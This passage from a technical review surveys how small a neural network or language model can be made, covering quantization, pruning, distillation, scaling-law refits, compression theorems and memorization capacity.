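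Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower task, gives the most striking numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task is the smallest number of adjustable values with which training can solve it to a given standard. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, cite a result by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) in which 200 values were enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90% of full performance. The weights have the form

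w = w₀ + P·z

where w₀ is the list of pretrained weights, z is the list of 200 adjustable values and P is a fixed matrix that spreads each value across the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used fine-tuning method, relies on a similar idea and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, an update of rank 8 takes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original.

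Neither result shows that the whole network could be tiny, because the model still needs all of w₀ to run. At 32 bits each, the 200 values take up 6,400 bits and the pretrained weights almost 11 billion. Those weights came from long training on a large amount of text. If w₀ were instead a list of random numbers that a short program could regenerate, the program and the 200 values would describe the network completely. The 200 values only select a point near w₀, and a small intrinsic dimension shows that the pretrained model could already do most of the task.

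Fine-tuning can make a network harder to factorize. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the weakest tenth of its components before fine-tuning hardly changed its accuracy, but removing the weakest components afterward reduced it sharply. The small change that fine-tuning makes apparently depends on these weak components, which truncation removes first.

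### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization keeps the same number of weights but stores each one less precisely. A weight stored in b bits can take 2^b values, and the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Four bits are enough for 15 values spaced 0.014 apart from −0.1 to 0.1. If the grid has to run from −1 to 1 to include a single weight of 1.0, the spacing grows to 0.14 and every weight between −0.07 and 0.07 is rounded to zero. Practical methods often limit extreme weights to a maximum size or give each group of weights its own grid.

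Weights can be stored in fewer bits even without rounding. Language models commonly store each weight in a 16-bit format, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Trained weights have similar magnitudes, so the exponent carries only two or three bits of information, and Xu puts the total at 10 to 12 bits per weight. A lossless code could therefore shrink the files by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 without changing any output. This is one of the few bounds on the compression gap that allow no error, but it reflects a wasteful number format rather than the solution that training found.

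Rounding the weights saves more. Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B-Base with BEST, then rounded the surviving weights to the nearest grid point without further training. Rounding to 8 bits barely degraded the model. Rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.41 (0.04 nats) at 70% sparsity and by 0.18 (0.01 nats) at 90%. *The Case for 4-bit Precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2023) had already argued that 4 bits is the best compromise between the number of weights and the precision of each.

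Networks can use fewer bits per weight if training accounts for the rounding, because the weights can then compensate for each other's errors. Carreira-Perpiñán and Idelbayev (2017), in *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets*, restrict the weights to a codebook of K values, so that each weight takes log₂ K bits. Their method alternates between two steps. It trains the weights while pulling them toward their current codebook values, then refits the codebook to the new weights. They report negligible loss with as little as one bit per weight. For language models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, trained networks whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits each. At 3 billion parameters, after 100 billion tokens, perplexity matched that of a 16-bit model. This is a tenfold reduction in bits for the restricted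 weights, far more than pruning or factorization has achieved at equal loss in a language model.

However, 100 billion tokens is little training by current standards. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang et al., 2024) and *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2025) report that models trained on more data degrade more when quantized after training. A network trained briefly may be easy to compress because it hasn't yet learned the details that require precise weights.

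The low-rank results only partly fit this pattern. When Sinha and Fleuret reduced the matrices to 80% of their size, Llama-3-8B, trained on roughly seven times as much text as LLaMA-2-7B, lost about twice as much. But Qwen2.5-7B, trained on even more text, lost no more than LLaMA-2-7B.

### Pruning and rounding together

The 4-bit results of Jang and colleagues let us compare pruning and rounding in bits. A network with 70% sparsity and 4-bit weights needs 1.2 bits per original position for the weights and 0.88 for the mask, which makes it 7.7 times smaller than the 16-bit original. A network with 90% sparsity and 16-bit weights is also 7.7 times smaller. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the first combination adds 0.31 nats of loss and the second adds 0.67. Extreme pruning is therefore an inefficient way to save bits, at least while the remaining weights are stored at 16 bits.

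Combining 90% sparsity with 4-bit weights makes the network about 18 times smaller, and the mask that records which weights remain then takes up more space than the weights themselves. Loss rises by 0.68 nats, so this doesn't show that the network could be 18 times smaller at equal performance.

*Compression Scaling Laws* expresses both sparsity and quantization as an effective number of parameters, which allows comparisons at equal loss. For example, if each 4-bit weight counted as 0.9 of an ordinary 16-bit parameter, a network with a billion 4-bit weights would have the same loss as one with 900 million 16-bit weights. The 4-bit network would take up 4 billion bits instead of 14.4 billion, so the 16-bit network would be at least 3.6 times as big as necessary. Like the earlier law for sparse networks, the formula applies only to the training and compression methods used to fit it.

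### Compressibility during training

Urdshals and colleagues try to explain why some networks tolerate compression better than others. They measure how much the weights can vary before the loss rises noticeably. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings, around the trained one, whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that a large volume of settings does almost equally well, so a description of the network doesn't have to be very precise.

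If the loss rises in every direction like a bowl, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights. Redundancy makes λ smaller. In the earlier example of the network w₁x + w₂x with correct output 2x, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 is a solution. The settings with a loss below ε form a strip around this line whose width is proportional to √ε. So λ is ½ instead of 1, as if there were only one weight.

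The step from λ to bits is short. Rounding on a grid with spacing h divides the space into cells of volume h^d. Urdshals and colleagues require a cell to be no larger than V(ε), which gives h^d ≈ ε^λ. Since a grid with spacing h takes about log₂(1/h) bits per weight, the number of bits needed is roughly

b* = (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

The argument compares volumes, but a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside the low-loss region. In the two-weight example with ε = 0.0001, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, or a grid spacing of 0.1. Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point can change the sum w₁ + w₂ by up to 0.1 and raise the loss by 0.005, 50 times the tolerance. But the grid also contains exact solutions, such as w₁ = w₂ = 1. The formula therefore suits a method that searches for a good grid point better than one that rounds each weight.

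Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models all trained on the same data in the same order, and their developers saved copies during training. For copies between steps 2,000 and 90,000, Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. They also rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids, each time choosing the cutoff for extreme weights that gave the lowest loss, and recorded the coarsest grid that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats.

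Over a large part of training, the number of grid intervals a model needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of about 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fits excluded some of the copies. In most models λ rose during training, so later copies needed finer grids and were less compressible. Factorization showed mostly the same trend, although it leveled off late in training for the largest model. The results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ.

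The close fit is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. Almost anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with the required grid, and plotting the grid against the training step gives similar curves. The formula also makes λ proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid intervals, whereas the straight line relates λ to the number of intervals itself. Linear and logarithmic relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

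The estimates of λ are also far too small to take literally. They are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With a tolerance ε of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and the formula implies that a few hundred bits could specify an entire language model. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the problems with current estimates, and they use the estimates only to compare stages of the same model's training.

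They also allow the compressed model to perform much worse than the original. The added loss they accept, 0.5 nats, is more than four times the difference in loss between LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. They chose 0.5 because the loss begins to climb steeply around there. Other tolerances gave similarly shaped curves, so the decline in compressibility seems fairly robust, but the experiment doesn't show how many bits a Pythia model needs to match its original performance.

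The decline may also be evidence against the idea that training gradually simplifies a network. If gradient descent kept finding smaller versions of the same solution, later copies should have been easier to compress. But the later copies also predicted text better, so they may have needed the extra precision for what they had learned since the earlier ones.

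## Distillation and smaller models trained from scratch

Pruning, factorization and quantization all start from the weights of a trained network. Another approach is to train a smaller network from scratch, either on ordinary data or on the larger network's outputs. If the smaller network performs as well as the larger one, its size is an upper bound on the minimal size, as a pruned network's is. It is also some evidence about the learnable minimum, because training reached it from random initial weights.

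### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a language model learns only which token came next in the text. In distillation, a student network instead learns from the probabilities that a teacher network gives to every possible next token. These carry more information. If the text continues with "Paris", the teacher's probabilities also show that "Lyon" would have been more plausible than "Tuesday".

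A network computes a raw score z for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 at temperature 1, but 0.690, 0.254 and 0.057 at temperature 2. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, both at temperature τ, the distillation loss is

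loss = −τ²·Σᵢ pᵢ·ln qᵢ

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A higher temperature gives more weight to how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens, and the factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients that more even probabilities produce. Many recipes also add the ordinary loss on the actual next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, for language models, a temperature of 1 gave the best students and adding the ordinary loss made little difference.

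In 2014, Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to reproduce the logits of deep ones. The shallow networks became more accurate than similar networks trained directly on the labels, so they could represent better solutions than ordinary training found. In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean added the temperature and named the method "distillation". DistilBERT, a well-known early distilled language model from 2019, has 66 million parameters and kept about 97% of the performance of its 110-million-parameter teacher, BERT, on a set of language tests.

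### When a teacher helps

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes, and in another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training length. The teacher's size affected the students only by changing the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss.

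Their fitted law has the form

L(student) = L(teacher) + m·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the student's size and D the number of tokens it trains on. The second term is the student's error in imitating the teacher. The factor m is not a constant. It grows as the teacher gets better, particularly once the teacher is much better than the student could become through ordinary training.

This is why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.4 and its student has an imitation error of 0.2, giving the student a total loss of 2.6. If a better teacher has a loss of 2.2, but its probabilities are so hard to copy that the imitation error rises to 0.45, the student's loss is 2.65. In the experiments, the mismatch between student and teacher always grew as the teacher improved. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the relevant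 gap is in how well the two networks can learn, and that a difference in size is only one possible reason for it.

Distillation beats ordinary training when the student has limited text or computing time. Ordinary training catches up for students of every size as they train longer, though it takes longer for larger students. If someone has to train the teacher first and uses it for only one student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total computation.

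For language models, the main benefit of distillation is that it saves data and computation. It doesn't seem to make small networks better than ordinary training ever could at the same size. This differs from what Ba and Caruana found for shallow networks, where the teacher made up for a failure of ordinary training.

### Pruning followed by distillation

A student can start from a pruned copy of the teacher instead of from random weights. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) introduced the Minitron models, which NVIDIA made this way from its 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. The method removes whole units or layers, which leaves an ordinary dense network, and then trains that network on the teacher's outputs alone. For models of up to 15 billion parameters, narrowing every layer worked better than removing layers.

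The 8-billion-parameter Minitron needed 40 times fewer training tokens than Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model of the same size. The 4-billion version scored 75.0 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 73.0. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 75.2 with only 2.7 billion parameters, so pruning a much larger network did not produce the smallest model available at that level on this test.

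*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applied the method to models from other companies. It cut Llama-3.1-8B to about 4 billion parameters, once by narrowing the network and once by removing layers, and the narrower network again did better on average. An 8-billion-parameter model made with the same method outperformed all the models of similar size in the comparison. Outside NVIDIA, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) uses the method to compress a Polish language model, and reports that Minitron compressed models two- to fourfold using less than 3% of the original training data. Those models scored up to 16% higher on MMLU than models of the same size trained from scratch.

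All of these comparisons are with other small models. They show that pruning and distillation can produce a good small model with little compute once a large one exists, but a compression gap of 2 to 4 would require the small model to match the large model it was made from.

### Newer small models and older large ones

The most dramatic reductions in size come from comparing models of different years. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, set out to measure them. They trained six kinds of small reference model, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for how the loss on test answers falls with size and data. A second curve, fitted with the help of stronger models, converts this loss into a test score. Running both in reverse gives a model's effective size, which is how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to get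 the same score. The model's capability density is

ρ = effective size / actual size

Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1. Taken at face value, this means a network a tenth of its size could have matched its scores, a compression gap of at least 10. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, have densities of about 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend that Xiao and colleagues call the densing law. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, describes an updated version with 51 models released up to April 2025, in which the highest density doubles every 3.5 months, or grows by a factor of almost 11 per year.

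*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found a similar rate without reference models. Among more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard that averages six tests, the size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

Compression methods did not cause this trend. Xiao and colleagues compared five pruned or distilled models with the larger ones they came from. Four had lower densities, meaning that their effective size had shrunk by a larger factor than their actual size. One of these was the 4-billion-parameter Minitron, made from Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, whose teacher had 27 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the other four had too little training.

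### How much longer training explains

Small models now train on far more text than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter (one that the model uses for a given token) has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. A formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it in 2022:

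L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from using finite data. A smaller network can match a larger one if it is trained on enough extra data to shrink the third term by as much as the second term grows.

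The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

For a network with 7 billion parameters, the size term rises from 0.0835 to 0.1827. To keep the total the same, the data term has to fall from 0.1632 to 0.0640, a factor of 2.55. Since D is raised to the power 0.28, this requires 2.55^(1/0.28), or about 28, times as much text, which is 40 trillion tokens. With unlimited text the data term disappears, so the size term can rise to 0.2467, its value for a network with 2.9 billion parameters. By this formula, Chinchilla was about 24 times as large as necessary.

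The result depends heavily on the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points read off a figure in the original paper. They found that rounding had distorted the published constants. The original fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's coauthors later confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows the results of the calculation with each set.

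| Constants | Predicted loss of Chinchilla | Tokens for 7 billion parameters to match it | Smallest matching network with unlimited text | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.937 | 40 trillion | 2.9 billion | 24 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.921 | 106 trillion | 3.9 billion | 18 |
| 2024 refit | 1.974 | no amount is enough | 10.7 billion | 6.5 |

Under the refit, the 7-billion-parameter network cannot match Chinchilla's loss however much data it trains on, because its size term alone is 0.182, while Chinchilla's size and data terms add up to 0.157. A 20-billion-parameter network could match Chinchilla if trained on about 16 trillion tokens.

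The refit is probably closer to the truth. It fits the data better, and it implies that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The published constants imply about 70. But all these numbers are extrapolations. The largest models used in the fit had a little over 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens, an eightieth of the 40 trillion in the example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as one extrapolates to larger amounts of computation. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), its errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

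Estimates for smaller reductions in size depend less on the choice of constants. A network with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, would match Chinchilla after 2.4 trillion tokens under the published constants and 3.6 trillion under the refit. Developers now routinely train on more text than that, so it seems safe to say that Chinchilla is at least twice its minimal size.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much of the densing law is due to longer training. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. A network of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as one of 47 billion parameters (18 billion under the refit) trained on 1.4 trillion. Longer training alone would therefore reduce the required size by a factor of 5.9, or 2.3 under the refit. The highest densities rose more than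 30-fold between Llama-1 and the best models of 2024, so longer training probably explains only part of the increase, though loss and test scores don't correspond exactly.

Comparing models trained with equal amounts of computation is another way to separate the effect of longer training from other progress. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6·N·D operations, so a network with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the tokens takes the same computation to train. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that models reach for a given amount of training computation. On four of six tests, the curves fitted to earlier models still held for models released up to March 2025. Scores on hard mathematics problems kept rising at equal computation. On the four stable tests, small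 models seem to have improved over those months mainly because developers trained them for longer.

Over a longer period, models did come to need less computation for the same performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared by all developers reduced the computation needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by a factor of 7.5. The least computation any major developer used to reach one low score fell 50-fold. However, the last model in that comparison is the 4-billion-parameter Minitron, and its computation figure corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens. The figure apparently omits the computation used to train its 15-billion-parameter parent.

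### Better data, teachers and tests

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more training text and better selection of it. Mertens and colleagues' results are consistent with a large role for data and other details of training. Even among models from the same company and period, after adjusting for computation, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. They estimate that Microsoft, whose Phi models were trained partly on text written by larger models, was the most efficient developer. Training on such text is a form of distillation, since the small model learns from a large model's output, so the effects of better data and distillation can't be fully separated.

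Developers can also train a model for the tests, deliberately or not. Xiao and colleagues warn that many developers now mix exercises resembling test questions into the main training text, and Puri notes that many people suspect small models of being tuned to score well on leaderboards.

Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4 with later, smaller models gives different reductions in size on different tests. It lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. That version scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters, about 130 times fewer. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Phi-3 Medium was rated 1,201, below GPT-4's 1,275. The first small model in the data to pass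 GPT-4 there was Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, about 67 times fewer than GPT-4.

New questions are harder to train for. *JFinBench* (2026) tests models on the latest Japanese certification exams in finance. Among nine open models, scores still rose with total parameter count (correlation 0.82). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored three models with about twice as many parameters. This advantage is real but modest compared with a tenfold reduction per year.

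Recall of obscure facts has not followed the densing law. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 100 open models questions such as when a little-known university was founded, and found no detectable improvement over time at a given size. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reviewed the study on the forum LessWrong, found that almost a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code didn't score models the way the paper described. But this result held up in every check they ran. A new small model that matches an old large one on reasoning tests may therefore know fewer rare facts, probably because each weight can store only a limited amount of information.

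The bound on the compression gap doesn't depend on how the smaller network was found, so of all these causes, only training for the test undermines it. But the cause affects what we can learn about training from the gap. Huang and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B with almost no loss in performance, which shows redundancy in that network. A newer model that is ten times smaller than an old one also learned from text that the old one never saw, so redundancy in the old model may not explain the whole gap.

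Such a comparison is fairly weak evidence against the idea that training finds the smallest network that fits its data, because the older model's data may not have been enough to identify the smaller solution. A fairer test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same text and check whether a smaller one matches the largest.

### Fewer parameters, more computation

Even with the same data, a network with fewer parameters may need just as much computation, as looped transformers do. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which solves puzzles by applying one small network many times. It keeps two lists of numbers, z and y, and updates them in turn:

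z ← f(z, y + x), repeated several times

y ← f(y, z)

Here x encodes the puzzle and f is the same small network in both lines. After many such cycles, the model produces its answer.

The model has 5 to 7 million parameters and solved 44.6% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring a rule from a few colored grids, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). Its predecessor, which used separate networks for the two updates, had 27 million parameters and solved 40.3%. Both models scored higher than many commercial language models. But they were trained specifically on puzzles, so this doesn't mean that a general language model could be that small.

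Running the network repeatedly also increases computation. If it goes through three cycles, each updating z six times and y once, it runs 21 times. For a network with 7 million parameters, that takes about as many operations as one run of an ordinary network with 147 million.

One of Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments reduced the number of parameters while keeping the computation about the same. Cutting f from four layers to two and repeating it more times raised accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 79.5% to 87.4%, probably because the larger network overfitted the small training set. The four-layer version therefore had at least twice as many parameters as it needed, but the experiment shows no gap in operations, since both versions used about the same number.

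## What can be proved about the minimum

Each compression experiment gives an upper bound on the minimum size of a single network. Mathematical proofs can cover whole classes of networks, and some also give lower bounds.

### Wide networks with few inputs

*Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ziyin, 2026) takes a fixed network with several wide layers and constructs a narrow network with the same number of layers and nearly the same output for every input in a bounded region. The width needed depends on the permitted error, the number of input variables and the size of the original weights, but not directly on the original width.

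The construction shrinks one hidden layer at a time. A layer with n units passes on the sum

y(x) = v₁·σ(w₁·f(x)) + … + vₙ·σ(wₙ·f(x))

where x is the network's input, f(x) is what the earlier layers compute from it, σ is the activation function, and wᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i. Near x = 0, a smooth function is close to a polynomial whose coefficients come from its derivatives at that point. With d inputs, a polynomial of degree k has

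D = (d + k)! / (d!·k!)

coefficients, so up to degree k each unit amounts to a list of D numbers. If the layer has more than D units, linear algebra guarantees that some D of these lists are enough to produce all the others by scaling and adding. The construction keeps those units, deletes the rest and recomputes the outgoing weights so that all D coefficients of the sum stay the same.

For example, suppose a layer computes tanh(0.1x) + tanh(0.2x) + tanh(0.3x). At x = 0, all three units have value 0 and second derivative 0, so up to degree 2 they differ only in their slopes, which add up to 0.6. The single unit 3·tanh(0.2x) also has slope 0.6 there. Its output differs from the original by less than 0.004 at x = 1 and by almost 0.07 at x = 3.

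The error shrinks roughly as (R/ρ)^(k+1), where R is the size of the largest input and ρ is a radius within which the polynomials converge. Raising k by one divides the error by about ρ/R, so the width required for a permitted error ε grows only as (log 1/ε)^d.

The proof needs R to be smaller than ρ. It also needs an activation function without corners, such as tanh or GELU, which rules out ReLU. Because the constants depend on the original network's weights, the theorem doesn't promise one width that works for a whole series of ever wider networks. But the most restrictive requirement is that the network have few inputs, as some values of D show:

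| Inputs (d) | Degree matched (k) | Units that are always enough (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 66 |
| 10 | 5 | 3,003 |
| 50 | 5 | 3,478,761 |
| 100 | 3 | 176,851 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 8,394,753 |

With two inputs, a layer of 1,024 units can shrink to 66. With 100 inputs, matching even the third derivatives may take more units than the layer originally had, so the theorem guarantees no reduction. The last row corresponds to the 4,096 numbers that pass from layer to layer in LLaMA-2-7B. Real data may vary in fewer directions than it has inputs, and Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 10 to 50 directions for common image collections, but their proof requires that the data not vary at all in any other direction.

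They also tried the construction on five trained networks, each with two inputs and three hidden layers of 512 units, which had learned a smooth function of two variables. With no retraining and a 5% increase in mean squared error allowed, the median network could shrink to 28 units per layer, which reduced its parameters from 527,361 to 1,737, a factor of 304. The factors for the five networks ranged from 58 to 523. None of the five met the condition that R be smaller than ρ, so the construction can work where the proof does not apply. Most of this gap is unused capacity, since the small network reproduces the large one's outputs and not only its score.

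Untrained networks of the same shape were far easier to compress. At 66 units per layer, the largest error was typically about 0.00000000003 for networks with random starting weights and 0.002 for trained ones. Training made the function more complicated, but it was still much simpler than half a million parameters allow.

### Theorems for other kinds of network

*A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves an earlier theorem that relies only on the units of a layer being interchangeable. Each unit is described by m numbers, its weights. When a layer has many units and their weights are bounded, many of the units are nearly duplicates. The method replaces each cluster of similar units with a few weighted representatives that have the same averages, average products and so on, which reduces n units to about (log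 n)^m. Ignoring constants, a million units shrink to about 2,600 if m is 3, but if m is 6 the formula gives 7 million, which is no reduction. In a layer between two other wide layers, m is in the thousands.

This rate is the best possible for interchangeable objects in general. The 2026 theorem improves on it by using the specific form of a network layer, but the 2025 theorem also covers training, showing that the compressed network learns in nearly the same way as the original. It is therefore relevant to the learnable minimum, which most compression theorems do not address, but only for very wide layers whose units have few weights.

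*Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) proves its bounds without assuming few inputs or a particular kind of data. The proof replaces a weight w at random, by w/p with probability p and by 0 otherwise. With p = 0.1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.3. The slope of the loss therefore has no effect on average, and only the curvature matters. The procedure repeatedly picks the weight whose replacement changes the loss least. If the average error over the random choices is small, at least one outcome must also have a small error. Unlike the theorems on strong lottery tickets, this one shows that the sparse network lies inside the trained network itself.

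The catch is how wide the layers have to be. In the simplest version, a layer can lose about 89% of its weights if

outputs / inputs ≤ 0.0011·δ·(c₁/c₂)²

where c₁ and c₂ measure the size of the weights and δ is an unspecified constant that depends on the permitted error. El Cheairi and colleagues report values of 5.5 and 28.4 for TinyBERT, a small language model. Even if δ were 1, such a layer would need about 24,000 times as many inputs as outputs. A second version, for a layer followed by a much narrower one, has similar requirements. The theorem helps explain why pruning gets easier as layers get wider, which their simulations confirm, but it gives no useful number for an actual language model.

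### Why nobody can compute the exact minimum

The procedure that Farrugia-Roberts gives for shrinking a one-layer tanh network exactly looks for four ways to save a unit, where unit i contributes aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ):

- If aᵢ is 0, the unit contributes nothing.
- If bᵢ is 0, the unit contributes a constant, which the output bias can absorb.
- If two units have the same b and the same c, one unit can replace both, with the sum of their outgoing weights.
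- If two units have opposite b and opposite c, one unit can replace both, with the difference of their outgoing weights, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Sussmann proved in 1992 that a network is already as small as possible if none of these applies. A computer can check all four quickly by sorting the units by b and c.

Few networks meet any of these conditions, because each requires two numbers to be exactly equal. A network with two units whose values of b are 1.000 and 1.001 is minimal by this standard, although merging the units would hardly change its output. Farrugia-Roberts therefore also defines the proximate rank, the smallest number of units to which the network can be reduced after changing each parameter by at most ε.

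This small allowance makes the problem much harder. Each unit can be treated as a point with coordinates b and c. Making units identical by moving each coordinate by at most ε is the same as covering the points with squares of side 2ε, so the minimum number of units equals the minimum number of squares. A simple method can miss the best covering. Suppose three units have the same c, their values of b are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and ε is 0.1. A method that centers its first group on 1.0 includes the unit at 1.1 but needs a second group for the unit at 1.2. Moving all three to 1.1 would leave only one unit.

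Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked efficiently, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. The proof translates logical formulas into arrangements of points, so an efficient method for covering the points would also solve a well-known hard problem in logic.

The proof relies on carefully contrived weights, so it doesn't show that trained networks are hard cases. Grouping data into clusters is also NP-hard in general, yet simple algorithms often do it well. A more serious limitation for measuring the compression gap is that the proximate rank considers only networks with nearly the same weights. A smaller network with completely different weights might do the same job, or might differ only on inputs that never occur. For networks with many layers, nobody has listed all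 the forms of exact redundancy. If any computer program counts as a description of the network, no algorithm can find the shortest description in every case. In practice, then, the best one can do is tighten the upper and lower bounds on the minimum size.

### How much information a network must store

At most 2^b networks can be described with b bits. Researchers get a useful lower bound from this fact by giving networks random information to learn. Suppose someone picks one of 2^K equally likely datasets and a network has to reproduce it. Different datasets need different networks, so most datasets need a network of about K bits or more. The argument fails for a single fixed dataset, because a designer could write its contents into the program that runs the network.

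Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, apply this to facts. They generated biographies of imaginary people, with random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and wrote them out as English sentences. Each person's facts take 47.6 bits to specify, not counting the name. With 10 million people, the names add about 4 bits each, so the whole set contains roughly 516 million bits. The network's loss on the words that state the facts shows how many of these bits it has learned.

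"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" measured how much factual knowledge networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The result hardly depended on the networks' design. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

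In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. They calculated how much a model had stored by subtracting its total loss on the data, in bits, from the total information in the data. As they added sequences, this amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

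Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored no data. Morris and colleagues note that their figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. The figures also depend on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* (2026) finds only 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorize random labels.

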